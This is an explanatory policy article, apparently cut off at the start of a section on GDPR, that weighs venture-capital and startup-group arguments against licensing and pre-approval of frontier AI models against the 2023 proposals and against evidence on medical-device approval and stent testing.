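# Venture-capital and "Little Tech" arguments against licensing and pre-approval of frontier AI models

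## Who speaks for "Little Tech" and what licensing would require

A licence for frontier AI would be a government permit to train or release one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and some AI executives have proposed licences and milder rules, such as mandatory safety tests and bans on releasing a model until its developer has taken part in testing. Venture-capital investors and startup groups have fought many of these proposals, arguing mainly that they would help the largest AI companies and hurt young ones.

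In 2024, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave the name "Little Tech" to technology startups, in contrast to "Big Tech", large incumbents such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In practice, the phrase covers both the startups and the people who lobby in their name. Their interests sometimes differ, because much of the lobbying comes from investors who also own parts of much bigger companies.

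### The speakers

In 2009, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz raised the first fund for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. According to Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, its latest funds totaled more than $15 billion, over 18% of all US venture money in 2025. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) describes the firm's politics as "entirely focused on defending Little Tech". But the firm has also invested in OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the research lab SSI, according to McCormick's *The Power Brokers*, a friendly guest essay on the firm's own site. *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026) notes that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. The firm also spends heavily on politics. It helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a fund for election spending, according to *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*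 (Johnston, 2026), a critical survey for the watchdog group The Midas Project.

If licensing did shelter OpenAI from competition, a16z would profit from its stake in the company, so its opposition is not simple self-interest. But as an investor in frontier developers, a16z also has a reason to resist safety rules that would apply to those developers and not to small startups.

Y Combinator is an accelerator that invests $500,000 in each very young company it accepts and coaches the founders for three months, in exchange for shares. According to its *Press* page, it has funded more than 5,000 companies since 2005. Of the five speakers here, it has the widest spread of small firms. It also owns part of an incumbent, OpenAI. Gruber (2026) put that stake at about 0.6%, worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, though the percentage comes from one unnamed source.

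The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) is the trade body for venture investors. Its members include venture partnerships, university funds and corporate venture groups, which are the investment arms of established companies. NVCA (2025) wrote to the Senate majority leader on behalf of venture investors "and the entrepreneurs they support" to back a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. Its position is milder than that letter might suggest, since NVCA also asks, on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, for a national strategy that "addresses frontier model safety" and for federal preemption (national law overriding state law) "where appropriate".

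Engine, a nonprofit active since 2011, comes closest to representing startups as a membership group would. It reports working with thousands of them, most of which cannot afford a lobbyist. Technology companies help fund Engine, but it says it operates independently of them. Campaign for Accountability's *The Lobbyist in the Garage* (2018) disputed this, noting that Google had disclosed funding the group every year since 2013 and that Engine had led several policy fights that benefited Google. That criticism predates the first licensing proposals by five years and is not evidence of who shaped Engine's views on AI.

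The newest of the five is the American Innovators Network (AIN), which a16z and Y Combinator launched on April 2, 2025 (Axios, 2025) with three AI and energy startups. A year later it listed about thirty partners, including the data company Scale AI, the drone maker Skydio, a16z itself and a16z's startup programme, Speedrun (American Innovators Network, 2026). The network's *AI Entrepreneurs Need Champions in Congress* calls for a national policy that "regulates the design, construction, and performance" of AI models, whereas a16z wants the law to regulate uses of AI, not its development.

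The five are not all independent of one another. a16z speaks for itself but also co-founded AIN, and NVCA's *Board of Directors* page has listed Vineeta Agarwala of a16z as chair. Chowdhry's *NVCA Appoints Gavin Christensen As New Board Chair* reports that Christensen, of the venture firm Kickstart, has since succeeded Agarwala. The five also don't speak for every startup. The AI Innovators Alliance (2025), a separate group of entrepreneurs, wrote to the Trump administration that spring in the name of "small tech".

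Incumbents do not all oppose Little Tech. Microsoft's *AI for startups* (2024) is a joint policy statement with a16z. In July 2026, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Nvidia all signed a letter against banning openly published models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). Anyone who argues that a rule protects incumbents therefore needs to say which ones.

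### Three kinds of startup

How much a rule on frontier models would affect a startup depends on what the startup does with models. Engine's *Veto of controversial AI bill opens door to better approaches* distinguishes among startups that build their own models, those that work with open-source models and those that use existing models.

Few companies train frontier models, because the computing and talent are expensive. Those that do can be startups with a small staff and no lawyers, yet still raise enormous sums. In the podcast *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025), Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy and previously a policy official at Meta, told the legal scholar Kevin Frazier that AI companies may take in large investments "right out of the gate". As a result, he said, a law that measures size by money raised can treat a small firm as a big one.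 This is a fair warning about drafting, but it does not settle whether a small firm should escape a safety rule when its model is as powerful as Google's.

A larger group of companies modifies models that others have published, for instance by training them further on medical records or legal documents. This costs a small fraction of the original training. A frontier rule could affect these companies directly if it treated anyone who modifies a covered model as a developer, or indirectly if it led the original developer to stop publishing. Engine raised the indirect risk in its *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025), warning New York's governor that making developers liable for what users do would reduce the supply of models, especially open ones.

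Other startups pay a developer for access to a model and build a product on top of it without changing the model itself, so a frontier rule doesn't require them to file forms or pass tests. However, they are exposed to delays and interruptions in that access. Engine's *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* recounts that federal export controls led Anthropic to take two new models offline for almost three weeks in June 2026, which disrupted organisations that were using them. These startups also benefit if testing catches a flaw before they have built a business on the model.

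In the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), Perault describes Little Tech as ranging from "a founder and an engineer" to later-stage companies with mature legal and policy teams. A cost that would put the two-person startup out of business may barely affect a later-stage company, and the two-person startup is very unlikely to be training a frontier model.

### The rules, from mildest to strictest

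Six kinds of rule might apply to a company that is about to train a new model and put it on the market. They differ in how much power they give the government over the company's decision.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or file facts about the model, such as test results or serious incidents | Nothing; it can punish silence or false statements |
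| Safety plan | Write its own plan for finding and limiting dangerous abilities, then follow it | Nothing in advance; it can punish a breach |
| Mandatory testing | Have the model tested, by the government or by others | Nothing, unless the law ties release to the testing |
| Deployment bar | Hold the model back until it meets a stated condition, such as taking part in a testing programme | Release, until the developer meets the condition |
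| Pre-approval | Submit each model and wait for a decision in its favour | Release of any model that officials turn down |
| Licence to train | Obtain a permit before training starts | The making of the model |

The biggest change comes between mandatory testing and the deployment bar. Under mandatory testing or any lighter requirement, a developer who has done the paperwork chooses its own release date, whatever the tests show. Under a deployment bar or anything stricter, the date depends partly on someone else. People often blur the further difference between a bar and pre-approval. If the bar only requires taking part in testing, a developer can still release a model that does badly, whereas under pre-approval an official can refuse.

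A scheme's name may not reflect how strict it is. A nominally voluntary scheme is *de facto* licensing if a developer has no practical way to decline, perhaps because the government is a major customer or holds other powers over the company. Such a scheme belongs with the stricter rules. A "licence" may amount to little more than registration if officials must grant it to anyone who fills in the form.

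The table ranks rules by control, and ranking them by cost would give a different order. An elaborate testing law with yearly outside audits might cost a company more than a quick approval. Some of the rules startups complain about most are not in the table, including liability for harm done by users and impact assessments, in which a developer sets out in advance how people might misuse its product. A legislature can add either to any of the six rules in the table.

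### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers who want to regulate only frontier models need a way to identify them before anyone has examined them. They usually set a compute threshold, so the law applies once the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, called floating-point operations or FLOPs, passes a set figure, commonly 10^25 or 10^26.

Engineers estimate the total for a standard language model with a simple formula:

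training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is below both thresholds. One with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens needs about 10^26. A chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years to train the second model, and 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days. Two founders renting a server would not cross either threshold by accident.

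Such a test is attractive because a developer can work out the answer before it starts, but it measures effort rather than danger. A fixed threshold covers more companies as chips get cheaper, and capable models can fall below it as training methods improve. Thresholds of any kind may also change how companies near them behave. Frazier, speaking of state privacy laws, described startups with a reason not to grow too fast in case they cross one. The law would also need to specify whose computing counts, because a startup that adds a little training to a published model may contribute only a tiny share of a combined total far above the threshold.

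### Open weights

Training sets the values of a model's parameters, also called its weights. These are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model. Companies that keep the file private offer access over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, fix faults and cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone can then download it, run it privately and train it further, including to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

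Many people call models with published weights "open source", though developers often don't release the training data or training code. Engine says startups like these models because they are cheaper and more flexible, and let startups keep control of their own tools. A company that has its own copy also doesn't need to worry that its supplier will withdraw the model.

### The four claims

The investors and startup groups make four claims against the rules. First, licensing and similar rules protect incumbents, who help write them. Second, compliance costs startups too much, because a firm without a general counsel must divert its few engineers to work that a large company gives to a department. Third, the rules reach further than their sponsors promise, covering startups as well as large companies. Fourth, open-weight developers cannot comply, because nobody can take responsibility for a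 model that anyone can alter.

These arguments apply more strongly to some rules than to others. The argument about incumbents is strongest against pre-approval and licences to train, because they give officials discretion over who may compete. A duty to publish test results may cost companies money, but it keeps no one out of the market. Perault's evidence on cost concerns impact assessments and outside audits, including the staff hours spent explaining a company's procedures to an auditor. This evidence counts against heavy testing requirements, but it has little bearing on a one-page disclosure or on waiting for a permit, where companies lose months rather than staff time.

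Whether a rule overreaches depends more on its thresholds and definitions than on its strictness. A licence that applied to five companies would spare startups that a loosely worded disclosure law would burden. The open-weight claim is strongest against duties that continue after release, such as monitoring users or shutting a model down. It is weaker against a test before release, when the developer still holds the only copy. Perault's complaint about a "patchwork" of fifty state laws is narrower still, as it gives no reason to oppose a single federal rule, however strict.

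## The 2023 licensing proposals and the charge that they protect incumbents

The best-known argument against AI licensing, that it would protect incumbents, began as a reply to companies that had asked for licensing. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and then Microsoft urged the US government to license the most capable models, and that September two senators published a similar proposal in outline. Congress enacted none of these proposals. Marc Andreessen and his colleagues at a16z saw the companies' requests as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which the largest firms in an industry shape its rules to their own advantage.

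### What the companies and the senators proposed

Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator before OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the three rules he proposed when Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, which together amounted to licensing and pre-approval. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Each model would have to pass set tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the developer's compliance.

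Altman wanted the scheme to cover few companies. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest to set, but that he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Startups, individual researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would work under a different framework. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency, and that he was thinking of much more powerful future systems. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), asks for something weaker, "licensing or registration requirements", and registration alone might not keep any company out.

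The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has founded AI companies, asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines, in which a developer would have to show outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its executive director told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

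Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* endorsed Altman's call for licensing and extended it to data centres. Developers would need a licence to train or deploy a highly capable model. The conditions might include advance notice of large training runs, testing by internal and external experts, and monitoring after release. The model could run only in a licensed data centre, although a developer could build its own and apply for a licence. Microsoft rents out data-centre capacity, so the plan would have regulated the company but also required developers without their own licensed data centres to rent from Microsoft or another licensed provider.

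Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced their version on September 8. The short outline published by Blumenthal's office would have made companies register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The outline leaves open whether officials could turn down a particular model, and it sets no compute threshold. It covers general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and also models for "high-risk situations" such as facial recognition, so a ten-person startup selling facial recognition would have needed a licence.

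Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed the outline before the same subcommittee four days after the announcement. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the outline's licensing regime a sensible balance between protecting the public and advancing innovation.

### The investors' reply

Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) already mentioned the fear of regulatory capture when it reported Microsoft's plan. Andreessen gave that fear its most quoted form in June 2023, in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on the a16z website. He borrowed the idea of "Baptists" and "bootleggers", which economists use to explain reform movements and which takes its name from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Fortune (2023) explains that the Baptists wanted the ban because they sincerely believed drink was ruining the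 country, while the bootleggers wanted it because they stood to get rich selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are those who would profit from restrictions on it.

Andreessen claims that the bootleggers usually win because they know what they want from the law and the Baptists do not watch the details. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger. This is weak evidence because banks might have grown as much or more without the law, and the essay includes no comparison to separate the effect of the rules from that of mergers, low interest rates or a growing economy.

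As an alternative, the essay proposes that the government enforce existing laws and use AI for defence, arguing that most harmful things someone might do with AI, such as hacking or making a bioweapon, are already crimes. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), a podcast episode, restated the firm's view that the law should address how AI is used. This approach leaves a gap, because criminal law mostly acts after the damage and needs somebody to prosecute. A test before release might find that a model gives useful help to a bioweapon maker, or does something dangerous that nobody intended. The preference for regulating uses is also not peculiar to startups, since IBM, an incumbent, had asked the Senate for the same thing a month before Andreessen wrote.

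According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen's closing plan would let large AI companies build as aggressively as startups, provided that the government did not shelter them from competition. Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, accused incumbents more directly in 2024. In The Information, under the headline *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*, he wrote that they had used a series of Senate forums on AI in late 2023 to push for licensing that would largely cut out their competitors.

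The Little Tech Agenda followed in July 2024. In it, Andreessen and Horowitz describe successful startups that grow dominant and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking laws that newcomers cannot satisfy. They cite health care, education and housing as sectors where capture has raised prices and held back quality. The agenda does not discuss any particular AI licensing proposal, and it gives no figures for its historical claim that capture has led to government-protected monopolies in market after market. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* later applied the bootlegger argument to advocacy groups, arguing that their work often helps entrench incumbents.

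All of this explains why a large company might want a licensing law, but it doesn't explain how the law would hurt the company's smaller rivals, as the charge of protecting incumbents requires.

### Four ways a licence could favour a large company

The simplest argument is about cost, because some compliance work is about the same size for every company. If that work costs $2 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue will hardly notice, while a startup that has raised $5 million will spend 40% of its money. But a startup with $5 million cannot train a frontier model, and for a company that can, $2 million is only 2% of the cost of a $100 million training run. The cost argument is therefore strongest when a rule reaches companies far from the frontier, as the Blumenthal–Hawley outline did with facial recognition.

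Delay is a separate matter, and for a well-funded startup it can be far more expensive than paperwork. A company that has finished a model but cannot yet sell it still has to pay its staff and its computing bills. The loss is easy to estimate:

share of capital used up = monthly spending × months of waiting ÷ capital

Suppose a startup has $300 million in the bank, spends $20 million a month and has no other product to sell.

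| Illustrative burden | Cost | Share of the startup's $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day wait for a decision | $60 million | 20% |
| 30-day wait for a decision | $20 million | About 7% |
| Compliance work | $2 million | Under 1% |

At this rate of spending, three days of waiting cost as much as the whole compliance bill. The startup began with enough money for fifteen months, so a 90-day wait leaves it twelve months to find customers or raise more money. An incumbent facing the same wait also loses sales of its new model, but it still earns money from the old one and from its other businesses.

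These sums could overstate or understate the cost of waiting. The engineers can start on the next model in the meantime, so the company doesn't waste the whole $60 million. But its finished model ages while competitors catch up, and investors may hesitate to put in more money until the regulator decides. The length of the delay also depends on whether the official review runs alongside the developer's own testing or comes after it. OpenAI told the Senate that it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and a regulator that began work when those tests began might add no delay. None of the three 2023 proposals set a deadline for the regulator's decision, so applicants could have waited indefinitely.

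A third advantage for large companies is access to the officials who decide. Their staff in Washington can call an official, explain a test result and find out what is delaying an application. Events in May 2023 offer some support for this. Altman mentioned in his written testimony that OpenAI had discussed AI with the president and vice president that month. When Senator Kennedy asked who might be qualified to run the proposed agency, Altman offered to send recommendations. Such access matters most when officials have wide discretion, and much less if they must approve, by a fixed date, any model that passes a published test.

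Large companies may also help to write the test itself, and the investors could point to Microsoft's own offer to do so. Microsoft wrote in its blueprint that it and other leading developers would need to help governments define which models require a licence, and it promised support in setting the conditions. One innocent reason is that in 2023 those companies knew more about frontier models than any government did, but a company asked to describe safe practice is likely to describe its own. Microsoft's conditions suited a developer that keeps its model on a server and watches how customers use it. A developer above the threshold could hardly have published its weights and kept to the conditions, because nobody could confine an open-weight model to licensed data centres once people had downloaded it. The conditions would therefore have removed a set of competitors, though Microsoft may not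 have intended that result.

The senators addressed part of this problem in their outline, where they called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff to limit capture and the movement of people between the regulator and the industry. Those rules would have reduced the value of private access, but they would not have stopped companies from supplying the tests or dealt with cost or delay. The senators could have dealt with cost and delay too, by setting a threshold that small companies do not reach and a deadline after which a model may go on sale if officials have not answered. The argument about incumbents is therefore stronger against the 2023 texts as written than against licensing in general.

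### Whether small companies could compete anyway

A common objection is that training costs already keep nearly everyone out of the frontier, so a licence would have almost no rivals to exclude. A joint statement that a16z signed with Microsoft in November 2024 supports this objection by describing investments in AI infrastructure "that only a Big Tech company with our scope and size can afford". If the barrier is already that high, a $2 million compliance bill adds almost nothing to it.

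The usual answer is that training gets cheaper. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) point out that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same path, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They also estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open-source language models of mid-2023, cost less than $1 million to train. Training took 384 chips about two months, or about 553,000 chip-hours. Chips rented for between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour, and the estimate holds at the lower price. The higher price gives about $2.3 million, which a startup could still afford.

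But these are the costs of matching a standard that another company has already reached. Reaching a new one can stay expensive for as long as the leading companies keep spending more. Falling costs therefore matter mainly to the companies behind them, and whether those companies need a licence depends on the threshold. A fixed threshold, whether for capability or compute, will cover more small companies as costs fall. If the government keeps raising the threshold so that it covers only the newest models, the companies behind the leaders won't need a licence.

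Altman and Microsoft both preferred a capability threshold to one based on compute. That makes sense for safety, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if it was cheap to build. But as such models become cheaper to build, a capability threshold would require licences from companies with little money, which is a difficulty for supporters of licensing. Altman's assurance that startups could carry on under a different framework was reasonable for 2023, but it could not hold for long if the threshold stayed tied to a fixed level of danger.

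### Incumbents that changed their minds

Another objection is that licensing's corporate supporters later lost interest in it, which would be odd if it were such a good way to shut out rivals. By May 2025, Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) called worlds away from his testimony two years before. Brad Smith, who had endorsed the senators' licensing regime in September 2023, signed the joint statement with a16z fourteen months later. It says governments should regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs, and should concentrate on how people apply and misuse the technology.

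Even in 2023, the incumbents disagreed. IBM opposed a new agency. Google recommended in a white paper that existing regulators update their rules for AI, and Microsoft's blueprint quotes that paper with approval. Ramaswamy's description of Big Tech pressing for licences fits OpenAI and Microsoft in that year much better than the incumbents as a group. Microsoft did not turn against all government action either. In July 2026, Smith said that officials had been right to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk in Anthropic's models, but that export controls were the wrong tool (The Next Web, 2026).

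A defender of the capture argument can answer that a self-interested company might prefer no rule, but favor one that burdens its rivals if some rule is likely. On this view, such a company had reason to shape the law in 2023, when Congress seemed likely to act, but could hope for no law at all by 2025. The record is also consistent with a less cynical explanation, in which executives who had sincerely worried about safety grew more worried about competition from China and about delay. Still, it is strong evidence against the idea that incumbents have a steady plan to get themselves licensed. Licensing could nevertheless protect them in practice, even if they never wanted it.

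### The investors' own interests

Critics suspect the investors of self-interest too. Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, replied to the agenda within a week in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). He describes a16z as a manager of other people's money that spends on politics to raise the value of its holdings. He notes that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political action committees, most of it into one that serves the cryptocurrency industry.

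Karpf's best point is that the agenda complains both about incumbents that stifle young competitors and about regulators who stop those incumbents from buying startups. An investor gains from both positions because it wants its companies to be able to compete with Google and also wants to be able to sell them to Google. But the two positions conflict on competition, since a startup that an incumbent has bought is no longer a rival. Anyone whose main concern was the concentration of the AI industry would at least hesitate over such sales.

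Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta, an incumbent, but Meta was not among the companies with most to gain from licensing. It published the weights of its main models, and conditions like Microsoft's would have made that very hard to continue. The joint statement with Microsoft is more awkward for a16z, because Microsoft had published the most detailed licensing plan of 2023. The statement shows that a16z will work with an incumbent when their aims coincide. It also shows Microsoft moving towards a16z's position, so it is weak evidence that a16z had stopped opposing licences.

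The complaint that startups lack access to government no longer applies well to a16z itself. Johnston reports that former partners of the firm have taken important government posts and that the firm successfully pushed for an executive order aimed at state AI laws. A founder with two employees still lacks that access, and a16z's influence helps only when the founder and the firm want the same thing.

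None of this shows whether licensing would protect incumbents. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whoever makes it. But a speaker's interest is a good reason to check claims about things only the speaker can see, such as what founders say in private, and to look for what the speaker has left out. The agenda, for example, doesn't mention deadlines or thresholds, which could remove much of the harm.

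Financial motives do not settle whether licensing is a good idea. OpenAI's possible profit from a licence does not show that dangerous models are safe to release untested, nor does Altman's statement to senators that he owned no shares in the company prove that his plan was wise. Andreessen accepted this principle in his a16z essay, where he wrote that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", but he then called AI safety researchers people who are "paid to be doomers". The same objection would apply to investors with stakes in AI companies.

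### Critics who are not investors

Scholars with different concerns reached some of the same conclusions as the investors, which helps the investors' case. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published their criticism on June 10, 2023, within weeks of Altman's testimony. They argued that licensing would fail to stop the people it most needed to stop, because criminals and hostile governments would train models without a licence. To catch them, officials would have to monitor data centres around the world, and do so ever more closely as the computing needed to train a model shrank. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing might delay the spread of any given level of capability by a few years.

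Kapoor and Narayanan also expected licensing to concentrate the industry, with harms beyond higher prices. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single security flaw affects them all, and a job applicant whom the model rates poorly may be rejected by every employer that uses it. A few developers would also gain influence over what people can say and believe. Kapoor and Narayanan described the lobbying for licences as itself a form of regulatory capture, which would let AI companies dismiss outside critics as amateurs.

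Their arguments that licensing is unenforceable and that it would concentrate the market are in some tension, because a rule that nobody can enforce should not be able to leave the market to a handful of companies. Both can hold only if honest developers obey the law and dishonest ones ignore it. That is plausible for models that are cheap to train in secret, but less so at the frontier, where training takes thousands of chips for months and is hard to hide. The enforcement argument is therefore weakest for the models that Altman and Microsoft wanted to license, though the concentration argument still applies to them.

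*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), by legal scholars and computer scientists at Stanford and elsewhere, examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. Stanford HAI's summary of the work for policymakers, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), warns that a single AI super-regulator could duplicate or contradict the many agencies that already oversee AI in their own fields. It also says that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" are hard to turn into a working test. A regulator that cannot define the test alone will have to rely on the companies that can, which supports the investors' worry about who writes the rules.

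Stanford HAI suggests a remedy quite unlike a16z's. It favours mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and outside audits under government supervision, which could help officials learn about the risks and check what companies tell them without a large new staff. Startups might not have to wait for a permit under such a system, but they would still have to pay for audits, which are among the burdens a16z complains about most.

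Some sceptics thought licensing would do too little. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls it insufficient by itself, especially if it covers only models above a certain scale, as Altman proposed, which would leave most AI products outside the system. A broader licence might protect more people, but it would also cover the small companies that a high threshold exempts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2*, accepts that regulation typically favours big players but finds the claim "bizarrely applied" to AI. He has a point about rules that cover only a few very large developers, since a startup outside such a rule has no fees to pay or approval to wait for. The effect on a new company that the rule does cover is much harder to predict, because no American regulator has yet run the licensing system Altman described.

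## What approval and compliance rules did to new firms in other industries

Nobody can yet test directly whether an AI licence would protect incumbents, but economists have measured what happened to new firms under similar rules in other industries. The nearest parallel to pre-approval is the American system for high-risk medical devices, which companies cannot sell until the government approves them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data, is more like the milder AI laws because it imposes duties and fines but lets companies launch a product without permission.

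### The wait for medical device approval

Before a company can sell a new pacemaker or heart valve in the US, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined 847 high-risk devices that were submitted between 1977 and 2007 and approved by the FDA. The agency sorts devices into narrow types, and Stern compared the first device of each type with the next one whose maker applied after the first had won approval. After adjusting for the company, its past approvals, the medical specialty and the year, Stern found that the first device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval.

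Stern estimated what the extra wait cost from the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, taken as 11.5% a year:

cost of delay ÷ development cost ≈ annual cost of capital × years of delay = 11.5% × 0.6 ≈ 7%

A high-risk device cost about $94 million to bring to market, so the delay cost between $6 million and $7 million.

The wait seems to have had more to do with unclear requirements than with officials needing time to understand a new technology. Stern found little sign of the second cause, since the first heart device of an official type waited five to seven months longer even when the FDA had already approved something that worked in much the same way. After the FDA published its criteria for nine types of heart device, waits fell by about six months, or 41%, on Stern's most cautious estimate. That result rests on only 64 applications, and the FDA chose which types to write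 criteria for, though Stern tried to correct for this by matching each device with similar ones that had no published criteria. In an extreme case Stern recounts, Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval in 2002, but the FDA then recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

The first firm to enter bears the extra wait, whatever its size. The wait helps incumbents only if small firms are less able to bear it, and Stern's evidence on that is thin. Stern counted heart-device makers as small if they were privately held, had annual revenue of no more than $500 million and did not belong to a larger company. These firms made 17% of the first devices and 23% of the later ones. When firms that had ever been part of a larger company were excluded, the shares were 7% and 14%. The first gap could easily be due to chance, and the second is only weakly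 significant. Stern's later article, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), also reports that small firms are less likely to be pioneers.

Even if the gap is real, approval may not be the cause, since inventing a new type of device also costs more than improving an old one. Small firms also made up a larger share of the followers, which suggests that they entered later rather than staying out. But Stern's data covered only approved devices, so a startup that ran out of money before winning approval would not appear in it.

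Approval does not have to penalise the pioneer. When Stern ran the same analysis on 693 new drugs, each later place in the order of entry added about 2% to the review time, so the first drug for a disease had a slight advantage. Drug companies know in advance roughly what the FDA expects, normally three phases of randomised trials, whereas device trials take many forms. Clearer rules may not explain the difference, because drugs also qualify for fast-track review much more often, but that explanation fits what happened when the FDA published criteria for devices.

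### What happened when approval became easier

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides stronger evidence for the investors' claim. It studies 12 types of device, including soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved on its own initiative from full approval to a lighter review. Under the lighter review, a company generally has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Rogers compared these devices with similar types whose rules had not changed.

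The number of new firms submitting devices of each type rose by 600%, from a very low base of one a decade to about seven. Companies with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by roughly 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. Some of the newcomers might have been incumbents under other names, so Rogers checked a sample of 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary.

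This is the best evidence in these studies that full approval keeps new firms out, and that it holds back inexperienced firms most. But the prices patients and insurers paid for procedures using the devices did not fall, despite the extra competition. Rogers found no statistically significant change in serious injuries and deaths, although the preferred estimate pointed to more hospitalisations.

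The FDA had also picked devices whose risks it thought it understood. Rogers estimates that moving a device type to lighter review worsens its safety record if the type is less than about 30 years old and improves it if the type is older. Frontier language models have been on the market for only a few years. Rogers's results therefore support relaxing approval as a technology matures, but give little support for skipping it at the start.

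The FDA still regulated these devices. In an industry survey, companies reported that the lighter review cost them $24 million on average and delayed them by ten months, compared with $75 million for full approval. New firms entered anyway, once review was cheaper and they could follow an existing product. The cost figures may be too high, because they came from 204 mostly young companies that had a reason to complain. In Europe, too, the claim that slow approval under the EU's current device law reduces innovation had until recently rested largely on companies' own reports, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review.

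### When testing helps the seller

Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad may avoid them all, or buy only from well-known companies. Official testing can solve this problem, in which case it may help new firms as well as cost them money.

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, measured the effect of approval rules on the market for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a blocked artery. Between 2004 and 2013, the EU required makers to show that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required proof that it worked. As a result, European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 in the US. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. About four-fifths of the stents sold in Europe never entered the US market.

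European doctors also knew much less about what they were buying. Researchers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA approved. While a stent was in an American trial, its use in Europe became steadier and rose on average. Grennan and Town found neither pattern among stents that were not in trials, which suggests that European doctors were learning from the results.

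Grennan and Town built a model of the market to weigh the better information that testing provides against fewer and later products. They estimated that the European market would shrink significantly with no testing, and that the EU could raise the combined benefit to buyers and sellers by 3% to 7% by requiring more testing. The US rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best possible ones. These estimates contradict the assumption that pre-approval can only burden an industry.

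Grennan and Town studied products rather than new companies, so their results do not show that testing helps startups in particular. A rule that makes a market larger can still leave it with fewer sellers. A startup without a reputation probably gains more from a respected test than a company doctors already trust does, but the test is also harder for the startup to afford. Their data cannot show which effect is larger.

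### How GDPR affected small suppliers

The GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018, and applies to companies anywhere that target people in the EU. Fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue. Because the law covers so many businesses, it is a good test of whether general compliance duties favour large firms.

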